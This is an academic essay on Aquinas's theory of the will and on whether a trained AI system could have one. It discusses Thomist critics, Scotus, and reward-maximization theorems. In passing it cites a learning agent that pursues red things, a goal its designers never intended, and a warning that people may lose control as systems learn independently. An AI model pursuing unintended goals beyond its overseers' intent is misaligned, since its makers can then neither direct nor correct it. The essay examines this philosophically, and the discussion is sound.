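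Andrews's argument depends on separating two kinds of responsibility. General responsibility lets us credit someone for an action, whether or not morality is involved. A runner deserves credit for a four-minute mile, and a skilled painter deserves admiration even if she is a scoundrel. Andrews thinks Aquinas does not require the person to have had alternatives for this kind of responsibility. For example, people's desire for happiness is their own even though they cannot help having it.

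Moral responsibility is stricter, and Andrews shows this with three people who do wrong under the influence of passion:

- One is in his right mind, could resist the passion, and gives in. He is guilty.
- Another has lost his sanity against his will and cannot resist. He is innocent.
- The last gets drunk voluntarily and then kills someone when he can no longer control himself. He is guilty.

Neither the insane man nor the drunk can do otherwise at the moment of acting, but the drunk is guilty because he could have stopped earlier. Andrews concludes that Aquinas requires alternatives for moral responsibility, but only at some point in the process that leads to the act.

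Hoffmann and Michon deny that Aquinas is a compatibilist, but they disagree with Andrews less than it seems. They too think that people will happiness freely but without alternatives, and that blame requires alternatives. They reserve "libertarian" for a view about free choice, whereas Andrews defines compatibilism in terms of general responsibility. Andrews admits that Aquinas gives no clear answer to the harder question of how a person settles on one alternative. He suggests that this ability may not be open to further analysis, and that anyone who demands a complete explanation of a choice has already assumed determinism.

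Andrews says that a running robot would not deserve the credit a runner does, though its makers might. So on his view, a machine could lack even the kind of responsibility that doesn't require alternatives. The reason would have to be that the robot's movement does not come from a will of its own, with an end that it understands. It can't be that the robot's behavior was determined, because people's desire for happiness is also determined. On Andrews's reading, the contrast with machines therefore depends less on indeterminism and more on understanding.

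### What directs attention

David Gallagher, whose work Wang draws on, argues that a person is not free if her choice simply follows from how goods appear to her. To be free, she must be able to influence which aspect of an option guides her.

This leads to a regress. Suppose that a man is looking at a cake and considers his health instead of the taste:

1. His attention went to his health because he willed to think about it.
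2. But Aquinas holds that people will only what they have first apprehended as good, so he must already have seen some good in thinking about his health.
3. His attention must have gone to that good, either because he willed it or for some other reason.
4. If he willed it, steps 2 and 3 apply again. If he did not, something outside his control started the series.

Dewan (1999), in *St. Thomas and the Causes of Free Choice*, quotes Gallagher's solution to the regress, which is that the act of will that directs a man's attention is the choice itself. In choosing to leave a cake, for example, a man makes health the consideration that counts, without first willing to consider it. Reason comes before the will only in the sense that it gives the choice its content. Gallagher concludes that there is "no series of acts and so no regress."

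Dewan thinks Gallagher misreads Aquinas, who explicitly describes a series of acts, as in his example of the medicine. The will acts at the beginning and again at the end, and Aquinas cares about which act causes which. Dewan agrees with Gallagher that the will must control deliberation, but he thinks it does so through earlier deliberation. The series therefore goes back until it reaches a first act of will that God causes. Dewan complains that Gallagher never mentions this outside mover, although Aquinas says one is necessary.

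Dewan's reading of the text is better supported, since Aquinas raises the regress himself in *On Evil* and answers it by appealing to God. But this answer explains how willing starts, not why the attention of the man with the cake went one way when it could have gone the other. God's movement of the will can't explain this if, as Dewan says, it inclines people to the good in general and leaves particular goods open. Gallagher's answer addresses the right moment, but if the consideration and the choice arise together, the consideration can't explain why the man chose as he did.

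Aquinas faces the same problem when he explains where sin comes from. Barnwell describes Aquinas's solution in *The Problem with Aquinas's Original Discovery*. A sin must come from some defect in the will, and the person must have caused that defect voluntarily. But if causing it were already a sin, that sin would need explaining too. Aquinas therefore looks for a defect that is voluntary but innocent, and finds it in not thinking about a moral rule. A carpenter doesn't have to hold his ruler all day, and goes wrong only when he cuts without using it. Similarly, nobody has to think constantly about the rule against adultery, and a person sins only by acting without considering it.

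Barnwell argues that this explanation fails on either interpretation. If the rule is not in the adulterer's mind at all, it is hard to see how he could be to blame for not recalling it, since nothing reminded him and he had done nothing wrong by letting it slip. If he has the rule in mind but acts on some other consideration, such as pleasure, then failing to use the rule seems to be the same as making the bad choice, so it does not explain the choice. Aquinas says that no further cause is necessary, because the will's freedom to act or not act is enough.

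In a language model, the learned weights and the text it has received determine which earlier words most affect the next one. Engineers call this mechanism "attention," but no act of will directs it. If Gallagher is right, human attention differs at the moment of choice because the person directs it by choosing. If the regress is real and Aquinas can end it only with God, then something outside both people and machines first sets them in motion, and the difference between them depends on the theological claim that God moves the will without determining what it chooses.

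### Whether there is one last end

Another dispute is about whether people have a single end. The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach accused Aristotle, whom Aquinas follows here, of a logical mistake known as a quantifier shift. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, gives its general form as a move from "for any x, there is some y" to "there is some y, such that for any x." Critics object that "every action has some last end" does not imply that "some one end is the last end of every action."

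Defenders of Aristotle reply that he never made this inference. Feser (2011), in *On some alleged quantifier shift fallacies, Part III*, asks whether Aristotle's words require the critics' reading. At a crucial point in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that if there is some end that we want for itself, and for whose sake we want everything else, it must be the chief good, but he does not say there that such an end exists.

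Aquinas does say that there is a single last end, but he doesn't commit the quantifier-shift fallacy of inferring this from the claim that every action has some end. In the first question of the second part of the *Summa*, he argues in separate articles that human life has a last end, that a person cannot have several last ends at once, and that a person wants everything for the sake of that end. He then asks whether all people have the same end. If he had relied on the fallacy, he would have thought the first conclusion was enough. His separate arguments may still fail, but a critic has to show what is wrong with them, not just point out the fallacy.

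Anscombe also objected that some actions may have no particular end. Scott MacDonald's 1991 paper *Ultimate Ends in Practical Reasoning* defends Aquinas against both of her objections, according to a 2010 blog summary. If the single end is a life complete in goodness, as MacDonald thinks, Aquinas can account for people whose purposes seem unconnected. The woman who studies for the sake of knowledge and cooks for her children may want both as parts of a good life, although neither is a means to the other.

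The difficulty is that "a good life" may just be a name for the list of things a person wants. The difference would show when she had to give something up. If she has an idea of how knowledge and family fit together in her life, she can use it to decide whether to spend the evening reading, but if she has only two separate desires, she can only compare their strength. Some people probably have such an idea of their lives as a whole, but it is much less clear that everyone does.

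MacDonald's *Aquinas's Ultimate Ends* (2001) replies directly to Grisez. The title of a critique of MacDonald, *A single ultimate end only for "fully rational" agents* (2001), suggests a narrower version of Aquinas's claim, which might hold only for people who have put their desires in order. Miriam, the devout woman who lies to her mother, would then be someone whose reasoning has gone wrong, and not a counterexample. But Aquinas meant to describe how all people will, and the narrower claim describes only how they would will if they were fully rational. Comparing a fully rational person with an actual machine would mean comparing an ideal with a working system.

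### Whether people want only what seems good

Aquinas's account also depends on the guise of the good. The philosopher Alex Gregory distinguishes this thesis from a similar one, the guise of reasons, which holds that we want to do only what we believe we have reason to do. He lists Aquinas, Anscombe and Donald Davidson among those who state the idea in terms of goodness.

Michael Stocker attacked the thesis in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). He argued that depression, exhaustion or despair can leave people with no desire for things they still consider good. Someone may agree that seeing her friends would be good and yet have no wish to see them. He also argued that people can want something because it is bad, as when someone wants to hurt another person simply for the harm it does.

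The cases of depression do not refute Aquinas, because his claim that people will only what seems good to them allows that they may see something as good without willing it. He also recognized the condition, repeating an older description of sloth as a sorrow that weighs on the mind until a person wants to do nothing. The depressed woman is a problem for philosophers who think that judging something good always brings some desire for it. Stocker's cases of malice challenge Aquinas more directly. He would look for some apparent good in the harm, such as the feeling of power or getting even. He can often find one, but the critic will ask why there must always be one.

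David Velleman argued in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) that the thesis confuses wanting something with regarding it as good. To want something is to regard it as something to bring about, which does not require regarding it as good, just as imagining something does not require believing it. Anscombe had discussed Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says, "Evil be thou my good." She thought we could understand him if we saw what good he found in evil, such as the freedom of refusing to submit. Velleman objected that this makes Satan too nice, because Satan would still be trying to pursue what is really worth pursuing.

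Kieran Setiya went further by questioning why anyone should accept the thesis. Its defenders usually start from the fact that people act for reasons, and infer that people must see something good in what they do. Setiya replied that this does not follow. Someone who acts for a reason needs a belief about what she is doing and why, but she can believe that something explains her action without believing that anything justifies it. A man may know that he is slamming the door because he is angry without thinking that his anger gives him a good reason to slam it.

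Defenders have answered these objections in two main ways. Joseph Raz limited the thesis to normal cases, in which people act intentionally because they believe the action has some value, so he could accept exceptions. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Appearances of the Good* (2007), kept the thesis general but weakened what it requires. On his view, to desire something is for it to appear good from some perspective, even if the person does not believe it is good. Slamming the door can appear good to the angry man although he thinks it is pointless, just as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

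Tenenbaum's version suits Aquinas's remark that revenge seems fitting only to the angry. But it risks becoming true by definition, because if every desire counts as an appearance of goodness, no desire could be a counterexample. Anscombe suggested an independent test. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, we ask what he wants it for, and if he can't name anything desirable about it, we don't understand him. Her example shows that people normally have an answer, but not that they must have one, so Raz's limited claim seems the safest.

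Exceptions to the thesis would make Aquinas's argument about particular goods easier to defend in one respect. If a person could refuse something without seeing any good in refusing, the objector could no longer predict the choice by comparing two goods and picking the stronger. But Aquinas could not accept such exceptions, given how he defines the will. They would also make people more like machines, since a trained system can steer toward an outcome whether or not anything about the outcome appears good to it, and on Velleman's view people can do something similar.

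### Scotus's two inclinations

John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308), a Franciscan philosopher and theologian, thought that even a perfect appetite for the good would not make anyone free. He took from Anselm of Canterbury the idea that the will has two inclinations. The inclination to advantage draws people toward their own happiness and fulfillment, and the inclination to justice draws them to love things for their own worth, regardless of personal benefit. A man who finds a lost wallet may want to keep the money because of the first inclination and to return it because of the second.

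Scotus uses a thought experiment from Anselm's book on the fall of the devil, about an angel with an intellect and an inclination to advantage but no inclination to justice. The angel would understand what was good for it and want that as strongly as it could. It could not sin, because it could not want its happiness less or differently. For Scotus, this angel has an intellectual appetite but not a free will. The inclination to justice makes freedom possible by allowing a being to moderate its pursuit of its own good.

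Scotus also rejects the idea that the intellect is the source of the will's freedom. Bowlin explains that, for Scotus, the intellect works as natural things do, because it cannot refrain from understanding something once that thing becomes intelligible to it. The will can want a thing, want something else, or want nothing. Scotus explains why it does one of these by saying that it is the kind of cause that does so, just as heat warms things because that is what heat does. He even denies that people in this life necessarily will happiness when they think of it. As he is usually read, they cannot will against happiness, but they can fail to will it.

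Aquinas denies that an appetite for the good seeks only its own advantage. He holds that people naturally love God more than themselves, as a hand naturally shields the body from a blow. The good in general is not the same as a person's own benefit, so in his view a single inclination can reach things worth loving for themselves. Scotus can answer that a person still has no power to hold back a love that comes by nature. The two therefore disagree less about whether people can be unselfish than about whether a natural inclination can be free. Scotus secures the power to do otherwise more firmly than Aquinas does, but he explains it even less, since he makes it part of the definition of a will.

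Scotus would place a reward-trained machine on the side of nature, however well it reasoned, because he places the intellect itself there. A second objective would not be enough to change this. A delivery robot trained to be fast but penalized for bumping into people will slow down in a crowd. Unlike Anselm's angel, it can hold back, but its training has fixed how much weight each objective gets, whereas Scotus thinks a free being must itself determine which inclination to follow.

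## Whether a human maker could give a machine a will

The engineers who trained the delivery robot decided how much speed and safety would each count. Aquinas would ask what kind of inclination they gave it. He never discussed whether people could build something with a will, but what he wrote about stones, clocks and God implies that they couldn't. Thomists, the philosophers who follow him, now use the same ideas to argue that AI has no will.

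### Arrows, stones and trained weights

In *Question Twenty-Two* of *On Truth*, Aquinas contrasts an archer's arrow with a falling stone. He calls the arrow's inclination "violent", meaning that its source lies outside the arrow and the arrow contributes nothing. The stone's heaviness is a form that God gave it, so the stone cooperates with God and in a way goes to its end itself.

Trained weights resemble the stone's heaviness more than the archer's push, because training changes the system itself and the change lasts after the engineers leave. An arrow blown off course by the wind stays off course, but a robot trained to pick up litter will turn back toward the litter if someone knocks it aside. The weights are something inside the robot that makes it tend toward litter, which is close to Aquinas's description of a form.

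Thomists can reply that weights are the wrong kind of form. Feser (2023) contrasts a liana vine with a hammock. The vine has a substantial form, which makes it the kind of thing it is and gives it tendencies of its own, such as growing. The hammock has only an accidental form, an arrangement that someone has imposed on materials, such as vines or rope, whose own tendencies don't include holding up a sleeper. On this view, a robot also has only an accidental form, since silicon has no tendency of its own to pick up litter.

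Feser's distinction between natural things and artifacts depends on what a thing tends to do by itself, not on who made it. Water that a chemist makes by burning hydrogen is as natural as rain. Being made by humans therefore doesn't by itself prevent a machine from having a will. To rule out such a machine, the Thomist has to show that no arrangement of parts could ever become a single thing with its own tendencies.

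In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek (2024) considers the objection that learning systems may develop goals their engineers did not give them. He replies that such goals still derive from principles the engineers introduced, and that AI systems are aggregates of parts, so their goals remain accidental to them. He calls this kind of goal-directedness "teleonomy", the biologist Ernst Mayr's term for behavior directed by a program. The term is awkward for a Thomist because Mayr applied it to living things, and wrote that an animal's purposive action, to the extent that its genes produce it, is no more purposive than a programmed computer's. If a program makes a goal external, then animals have external goals too, which Tabaczek denies.

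A trained system also differs from both the arrow and the stone. Aquinas says that a thing directed by another tends toward whatever the director intends, as an arrow flies toward the archer's target. Turner's agent may learn to seek red things because its goal happened to be red, though nobody intended it to. Aquinas thinks unintended effects happen by chance and therefore only rarely, but this agent would go to red things every time.

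### Control over one's own inclinations

A machine that resembled a stone would still be far from having a will, because a stone has no control over its inclination. Aquinas argues that a stone cannot even move itself, because it is too simple to have one part that moves another and because the forms of mere bodies are too material to start a movement. The first reason does not apply to a robot, whose computer drives its motors.

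Aquinas says an animal can't help craving what attracts it because its appetite works through a bodily organ. That makes the appetite much like other bodies, which are moved more than they move other things. He thinks a rational being can determine its own inclination because its will uses no bodily organ.

If Aquinas is right, making a machine more complex would not give it a will. Suppose a program reviewed its goals each night and deleted the ones that conflicted. It would carry out the review through physical parts, and on his account those parts could not give it control over the result, however many layers of review the engineers added.

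Aquinas thinks a being can have a will without choosing all its inclinations. He says that "the will itself is a nature" and compares it to the eye, which sees color but also feels heat and cold, as any organ of touch does. Similarly, the will determines itself toward some things but also has a natural, God-given tendency toward happiness. In *Of That Which Moves The Will*, a question of the *Summa*, he adds that an act can be voluntary even though its first cause is outside the person, as long as its immediate source is within. The fact that engineers gave a system its goal therefore doesn't prove that it has no will, but to have one, it would also need to determine something for itself.

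### Whether a particular cause can give a universal inclination

*Of That Which Moves The Will* also contains the closest thing in Aquinas to an argument that engineers could not make a will. He asks whether anything outside a person, other than God, can move the will from within. A man can throw a stone upward, but he can't make rising natural to it, because he did not give the stone its nature. In the same way, other people can offer someone attractive things, but only the cause of her will can move it from within.

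Aquinas gives two reasons why this cause must be God. God alone creates the rational soul, to which the will belongs. And the will is directed to the universal good, whereas every created thing is only a particular good, and "a particular cause does not give a universal inclination." Applied to machines, the second reason yields this argument:

1. A will is an inclination to the universal good.
2. Only a universal cause can give a universal inclination.
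3. A human engineer is a particular cause.
4. So a human engineer cannot give a machine a will.

Aquinas supports step 2 by comparing the will with primary matter, which in his physics is the bare capacity to take on any form. A carpenter can make wood into a table, but Aquinas thinks no limited agent could create that bare capacity. He thinks the will's capacity to want any good must likewise have an unlimited source.

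Limited causes do seem to produce things with unlimited reach. A programmer who has worked through a few dozen multiplication problems can write a short program that multiplies any two whole numbers, given enough time and memory. A Thomist can answer that the programmer already understood multiplication in general, so the program got its generality from her intellect. This is a fair answer, but she also understands goodness in general, so the Thomist needs a further reason why that understanding doesn't let her build a machine that wills.

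Parents are a harder case because they are also particular causes, yet their children have wills. Aquinas would answer with his first reason, that parents contribute to the child's body while God creates the soul. The second reason therefore can't explain on its own how children come to have wills, and a reader who doubts that God creates each soul has little reason to accept that second reason.

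The answer about parents also leaves open that God might give a soul to something engineers had built. Alan Turing raised this possibility in 1950, when he replied to theological critics that people who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do. Tabaczek describes the human soul as the form of an organic human body, whose matter has to suit it, so on his account a computer could not have a human soul. That would not rule out God creating some other rational being with a metal body, and Aquinas believed in angels, which have intellects and wills without bodies. Aquinas's argument limits what human makers can do by themselves.

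The phrase "universal good" is also ambiguous, as Pruss noticed. In Aquinas's proof it refers to God, and it is natural to think that only God could direct a creature to himself. But step 1 is most plausible if it means that a will can want anything under the general description "good", and it is much less obvious that only God could produce that kind of inclination.

### Order without reason in a clock

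In *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals?*, Aquinas compares animals with "clocks and all engines put together by the art of man" to explain how a hound chasing a stag can seem to reason. He argues that a mover's power shows in what it moves, and that natural things are related to God's art as artifacts are to human art. The order in a bee's work is therefore real, but it comes from God's reason rather than the bee's.

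Behavior that looks intelligent may show only that someone intelligent arranged it, and a chatbot's sensible answer could be an example. But it does not follow that everything with a maker lacks reason, because Aquinas thinks God made people and gave them reason. He therefore needs another way to tell a hound from a person, and relies on his claim that animals of one nature all behave alike.

A language model does badly if the test is whether it could act differently in exactly the same state. Two copies with the same weights, the same prompt and the same random numbers will in principle give the same answer. We can see the model fail because engineers can run the test on it, whereas nobody has ever put a person into exactly the same state twice to see whether she would act differently the second time.

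Clocks also differ from trained networks in how they get their order. A clockmaker works out how many teeth each wheel needs and can explain why the hands move as they do. Engineers who train a network choose the data and the procedure, but often can't explain a particular answer. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, acknowledges that AI can take "paths that humans cannot reconstruct". If the order in a network's answers comes from someone else's reason, it can't all come from the engineers. In *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the Pontifical Academy of St. Thomas Aquinas, Pakaluk (2026) attributes it to the people whose words the network learned from. He holds that AI predicts the speech of people who understand, without understanding anything itself.

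### What present-day Thomists allow machines

Recent Thomist writers agree that machines have no will and that engineers cannot give them one. They disagree about how much a machine could have without a will.

Tabaczek thinks a machine might have virtues if a virtue is only a stable disposition that makes something better at what it does. His example is a text editor that learns to recognize words missing from its dictionary. The full Thomist definition also requires an intellect, emotions and a direction toward the ultimate end of human life, so he would speak only of "machine" prudence in, for example, a system that diagnoses disease. He gives little weight to arguments from what computers can't do yet, because the field changes so fast. He quotes one such argument from 2022, that the most articulate computers could not meaningfully debate a sharp toddler, which is long out of date.

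Xu, in *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?*, considers a proposed AI adviser that would question people about their moral decisions, for instance by asking whether they realize that two of their claims contradict each other. Xu thinks it could have only "delegated virtues". It would lack the mind and will in which Aquinas places virtue, and its purposes would come from its designers. Xu distinguishes delegating to someone who shares our values from delegating by instructions detailed enough to cover every situation, and puts AI in the second group. That describes a hand-written program better than a language model. Engineers cannot write instructions for every conversation, so they must rely on the model to extend what it has learned, without being sure that it shares their values.

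Mullins (2025), in *Skynet Meets Planet of the Snakes*, attributes the most to machines. Mullins imagines a planet where snakes have evolved to hunt in organized groups and have wiped out the human population. The snakes need no reason or will, only appetites that respond to what they sense. Mullins thinks engineers could reproduce such appetites, with sensors in place of sense organs and learning algorithms in place of conditioning. A machine without a will could then be as dangerous as a predator. The comparison with snakes fits a trained system better than the comparison with a clock does, because the system responds to whatever it detects. But a sensory appetite in Aquinas's sense requires an animal that perceives something, and a machine might copy the snakes' behavior without perceiving anything.

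The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* does not explicitly discuss whether a machine could have a will. It places the freedom of the will in the soul and holds that only human beings, never machines, are moral agents. It quotes Pope Francis as saying that a machine "makes a technical choice" whereas human beings "in their hearts are capable of deciding." Aquinas would not have called even the machine's selection a choice, since he denied that a sheep chooses its grass. The note also holds that AI systems ultimately pursue goals people have assigned to them. Turner's red-seeking agent would be an exception, and the note warns that people may lose some control as systems learn more independently. Ramos-Zaga (2026) likewise denies that AI can be a moral subject or an independent source of norms, and concludes that human moral judgment should govern the design of algorithms.

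### Whether the intellect is immaterial

Aquinas's claim that rational beings control their inclinations depends on his view that the intellect and will use no bodily organ. In *Of That Which Moves The Will*, he also infers from this view that no body can act on the will directly. He was answering people who believed that the stars control what we choose.

Aquinas accepted that bodies affect choices. Cold weather makes people want a fire, and passions, which depend on the body, change what seems good to them. He also accepted that astrologers' predictions about people mostly come true, because most people follow their passions and only the wise resist. A Thomist can similarly say that a brain injury affects someone's choices by changing what she feels and imagines, and so what her will has to choose from. This explanation fits almost anything neuroscientists might discover about the brain,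 so their discoveries do little to support it.

Thomists argue that whatever grasps a general concept can't itself be a particular material thing. Any drawing of a triangle has sides of particular lengths, but the concept of a triangle covers every triangle. Mullins adds Aquinas's principle that a lesser thing cannot produce a greater one, so no bodily power could produce an intellect.

Pasnau objects that the argument confuses what a thought represents with what the thought is made of. The printed word "triangle" is one patch of ink, yet it stands for all triangles. Mullins replies that the act of understanding is immaterial, although it always depends on physical processes. The reply compares this to the difference between whistling and appreciating one's own whistle. The comparison shows that appreciating a tune isn't a movement of the lips, but the appreciation could still be brain activity.

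A better reply is that the ink means something only because readers give it meaning, whereas a person's thoughts have meaning without a reader. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. Lazzari (2025), in a lecture for the Thomistic Institute, argues that AI lacks it, along with genuine abstraction. If so, a network's internal numbers would refer to triangles, or to goodness, only because people interpret them that way. But this would make a machine with a will impossible in principle only if no material thing could have meaning of its own, and philosophers of mind have not settled that.

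Anyone who thinks the human mind is material has to accept that at least one material thing, the brain, can do whatever people do when they will, but may still doubt that a computer could. Tabaczek points out that philosophers who identify thoughts with biological brain processes would probably reject human-like AI too. He does not discuss functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role. Functionalism is more favorable to machines because silicon might play the same role. If the intellect is not immaterial, whether a machine could have a will depends partly on which of these theories is right.

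Mullins makes the Thomist position harder to test by insisting that rationality is "a state of being not a ticklist of sophisticated behaviours." On that view, nothing a machine did could count as evidence that it was rational. Yet Mullins also cites Aquinas's principle that we know the soul's powers through their acts. If a machine did what people do by reasoning, a Thomist who accepts that principle would need to explain how the machine did it without reasoning itself. The most likely explanation is Pakaluk's, that the reasoning belongs to the people who wrote the text.

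### Text written by millions of people

Step 3 of the argument about causes is easiest to accept when a machine has one maker with one purpose, such as someone who builds a thermostat to keep a room at 20 degrees. A language model, however, first learns from text in which millions of people want, praise, regret and argue about nearly everything anyone finds good. The text has no single aim, and some experiments suggest that models form broad representations of good and bad.

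Thomists can answer that many particular causes do not add up to a universal one. Each writer had limited goods in mind, and a list of every good that anyone has mentioned would still be a list of limited goods. But a model can apply the word "generous" to an act that no one has described before, so it has learned something more general than its examples. Thomists would have to say that this is still the wrong kind of generality, either because the model does not understand what it has learned or because what it has learned falls short of goodness itself.

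To argue that an AI lacks understanding, Pakaluk considers what happens when people find that they have contradicted themselves. He imagines a Protestant who believes that Scripture alone is the rule of faith, until a friend argues that Scripture does not teach this rule. The man's response will change him, whether he avoids thinking about the problem and becomes more thoughtless or spends years working it out. An AI will assert a contradiction if a user asks it to, and it has no continuing life that the contradiction could damage.

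An actor will also say contradictory things on request, so that part of the comparison proves little. Pakaluk's stronger point is that the contradiction matters to the man because he wants to believe what is true. Pakaluk thinks AI has no such end, "only the operational goal of predicting the next token." This overlooks later training, in which engineers can reward correct answers and so train a system toward truth to some extent, although a Thomist would say that the aim is still the engineers'.

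The Thomist can give a stronger answer by distinguishing between knowing about a good and wanting it. A biographer can learn exactly what a miser wanted without caring about money herself. Similarly, a model may learn from text what people find good without having any inclination toward it. If training by reward supplies the inclination, it does so through a score that particular people chose, so the inclination still comes from a maker with limited aims.

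But training on text also affects what a model does, because a model that has learned to continue stories about people pursuing goals can produce the next step in a plan. So the two stages don't divide neatly into one that gives knowledge and one that gives inclination. Even if they did, the Thomist's answer would work only if every score an engineer could choose were narrower than the good.

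## Whether the good can be written as a quantity to maximize

Aquinas holds that the will can desire anything good, so a single score could cover the same range only if every good, from soup to friendship, could be measured on one scale. Economists and computer scientists have proved under what conditions a single number can represent an agent's preferences. Nobody disputes the proofs, but people disagree about whether human preferences, or the goods themselves, meet those conditions.

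### What the utility theorem shows

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some number, which economists call utility. An expected value is an average that weights each outcome by its probability. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the conditions with snacks. Suppose Clara likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate.

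- Completeness: given any two options, Clara prefers one or is indifferent. Indifference is a definite attitude, and differs from having no preference at all.
- Transitivity: because she prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, she prefers apples to chocolate.
- Independence: because she prefers apples to bananas, she would rather flip a coin for an apple or chocolate than flip the same coin for a banana or chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
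- Continuity: some gamble between an apple and chocolate is worth exactly as much to her as a banana for certain.

The last condition lets us assign numbers to preferences. If Clara is indifferent between a banana and a 70 percent chance of an apple with a 30 percent chance of chocolate, we can give chocolate a utility of 0, an apple 1 and a banana 0.7. The values 10, 30 and 24 would represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

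Utilities and rewards are numbers that summarize prior preferences. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares utilities and rewards to the form of a sentence, and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7, for example, has no meaning until we know how the rewards rank one behavior against another.

So the theorem does not show what motivates Clara. Light passing from air into water takes the quickest route without comparing routes. Clara might likewise choose without calculating, wanting the apple because she sees it as good, or out of habit. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, the philosopher Koons separates the claim that numbers can represent someone's choices from the claim that those numbers make the choices rational. Decision theory supports the first claim, but he sees little reason to believe the second.

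Aquinas could therefore accept the theorem without changing his account of the will. By the same reasoning, we can't infer that a machine lacks a will merely because its behavior fits a utility function.

Decision theorists defend the conditions by showing how people who violate them can lose out. If Clara also preferred chocolate to apples, a trader could charge her a penny for each swap and lead her in a circle until her money ran out. But as Koons notes, such arguments show only that she needs some consistent way of weighing things. Many would do, and the arguments don't show that any one of them is correct.

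### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and suggested that intelligence could arise from maximizing reward. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, for example, would have to learn to recognize dirty dishes, predict messes from conversation and persuade children to be tidier.

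Bowling and colleagues worked out what the older hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of an agent's observations and actions. If the preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a suitable reward always exists, because a designer can reward each event by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But calculating that reward may require remembering the whole history.

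Engineers usually prefer a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the preferences also meet a fifth condition. Adding the same experience to the start of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor that depends only on that experience, but it may not reverse their order. In symbols:

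u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the opening experience, h is the history that follows, u is utility, r is the reward for t, and γ is the discount, a number from 0 to 1.

A tourist who wants variety violates this condition. She prefers the beach in the afternoon if she spent the morning in a museum, but prefers the museum if she spent the morning at the beach. Her ranking of the afternoons depends on her morning, so no Markov reward based only on the present activity can represent what she wants.

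The result replaces a vague question about goals with five more definite ones, but it doesn't confirm or refute the reward hypothesis. The question about completeness matters most for Aquinas. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals that don't involve incomparable or incommensurable goods.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

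Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. Singh and Precup, two of the four people who wrote *Reward is enough*, also co-wrote this paper. In one of its examples, an agent faces two situations with the same two possible actions and must not take the same action in both.

Suppose that a robot visits the north room and then the south room of a museum every night, and in each room it switches on either a red or a blue lamp. The owner wants one lamp of each color and does not care which goes where. Let the rewards be a for red and b for blue in the north room, and c for red and d for blue in the south room. The four possible nights then score as follows:

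| North lamp | South lamp | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | a + d |
| Blue | Red | Yes | b + c |
| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Blue | Blue | No | b + d |

The totals for the two acceptable nights add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable nights. If each acceptable night scored higher than each unacceptable one, the first sum would be larger than the second. So no choice of rewards expresses what the owner wants.

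Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small simulated environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and tested 200 tasks in each setting. Nearly every setting included tasks that no Markov reward could express. They also found an efficient way to construct a suitable reward whenever one exists.

The museum's owner can easily fix this, though. If the robot's description of its situation in the south room includes the color of the north lamp, the owner can reward it for mismatched colors. A reward could also express the tourist's preferences if her situation included how she spent the morning. These examples show that a reward may have to depend on earlier events, which is a much weaker conclusion than that some goods cannot be measured.

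Another of Abel's examples, in which the task specifies what the agent should do in a situation it never reaches, bears more directly on Aquinas. Suppose two cashiers never get a chance to steal, but the first would take the money and the second would not. They act identically, so any reward based on what happens gives them equal totals. Aquinas, who regards a virtue as a lasting disposition, would still call the second more honest. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that preferences between policies concern only the histories those policies produce. An engineer could stage a temptation during training and reward honesty there, but the reward would still not cover temptations that nobody staged.

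### Limits, priorities and balance

Critics of *Reward is enough* doubt that one number can adequately represent several objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue for giving an agent a separate reward for each objective. They note that animals have to manage hunger, thirst, pain and social contact, which matter on different time scales. An animal has to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours.

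They also point out that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose a student can spend the summer entirely on music, entirely on sports, or on both. The first plan scores 10 for music and 0 for sports, the second 0 and 10, and the mixed plan 4 and 4. With weights that add up to 1, the mixed plan always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. No weighting selects the mixed plan, even if she sensibly prefers it. This is a limitation of weighted sums, not of numbers in general. Multiplying the two scores, for example, gives the mixed plan 16 and the others 0.

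Strict priorities are harder to express as a single quantity. Someone may hold that no amount of money justifies even the slightest chance of betraying a friend, and use money only to decide between equally loyal options. Her ranking violates continuity, because she would always choose a smaller sum with no chance of betrayal over a larger sum with some chance of it. Vamplew and colleagues note that a single number can't represent these orderings, called lexicographic. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes axioms for agents that have them. A Christian who puts God before everything else might describe her priorities this way.

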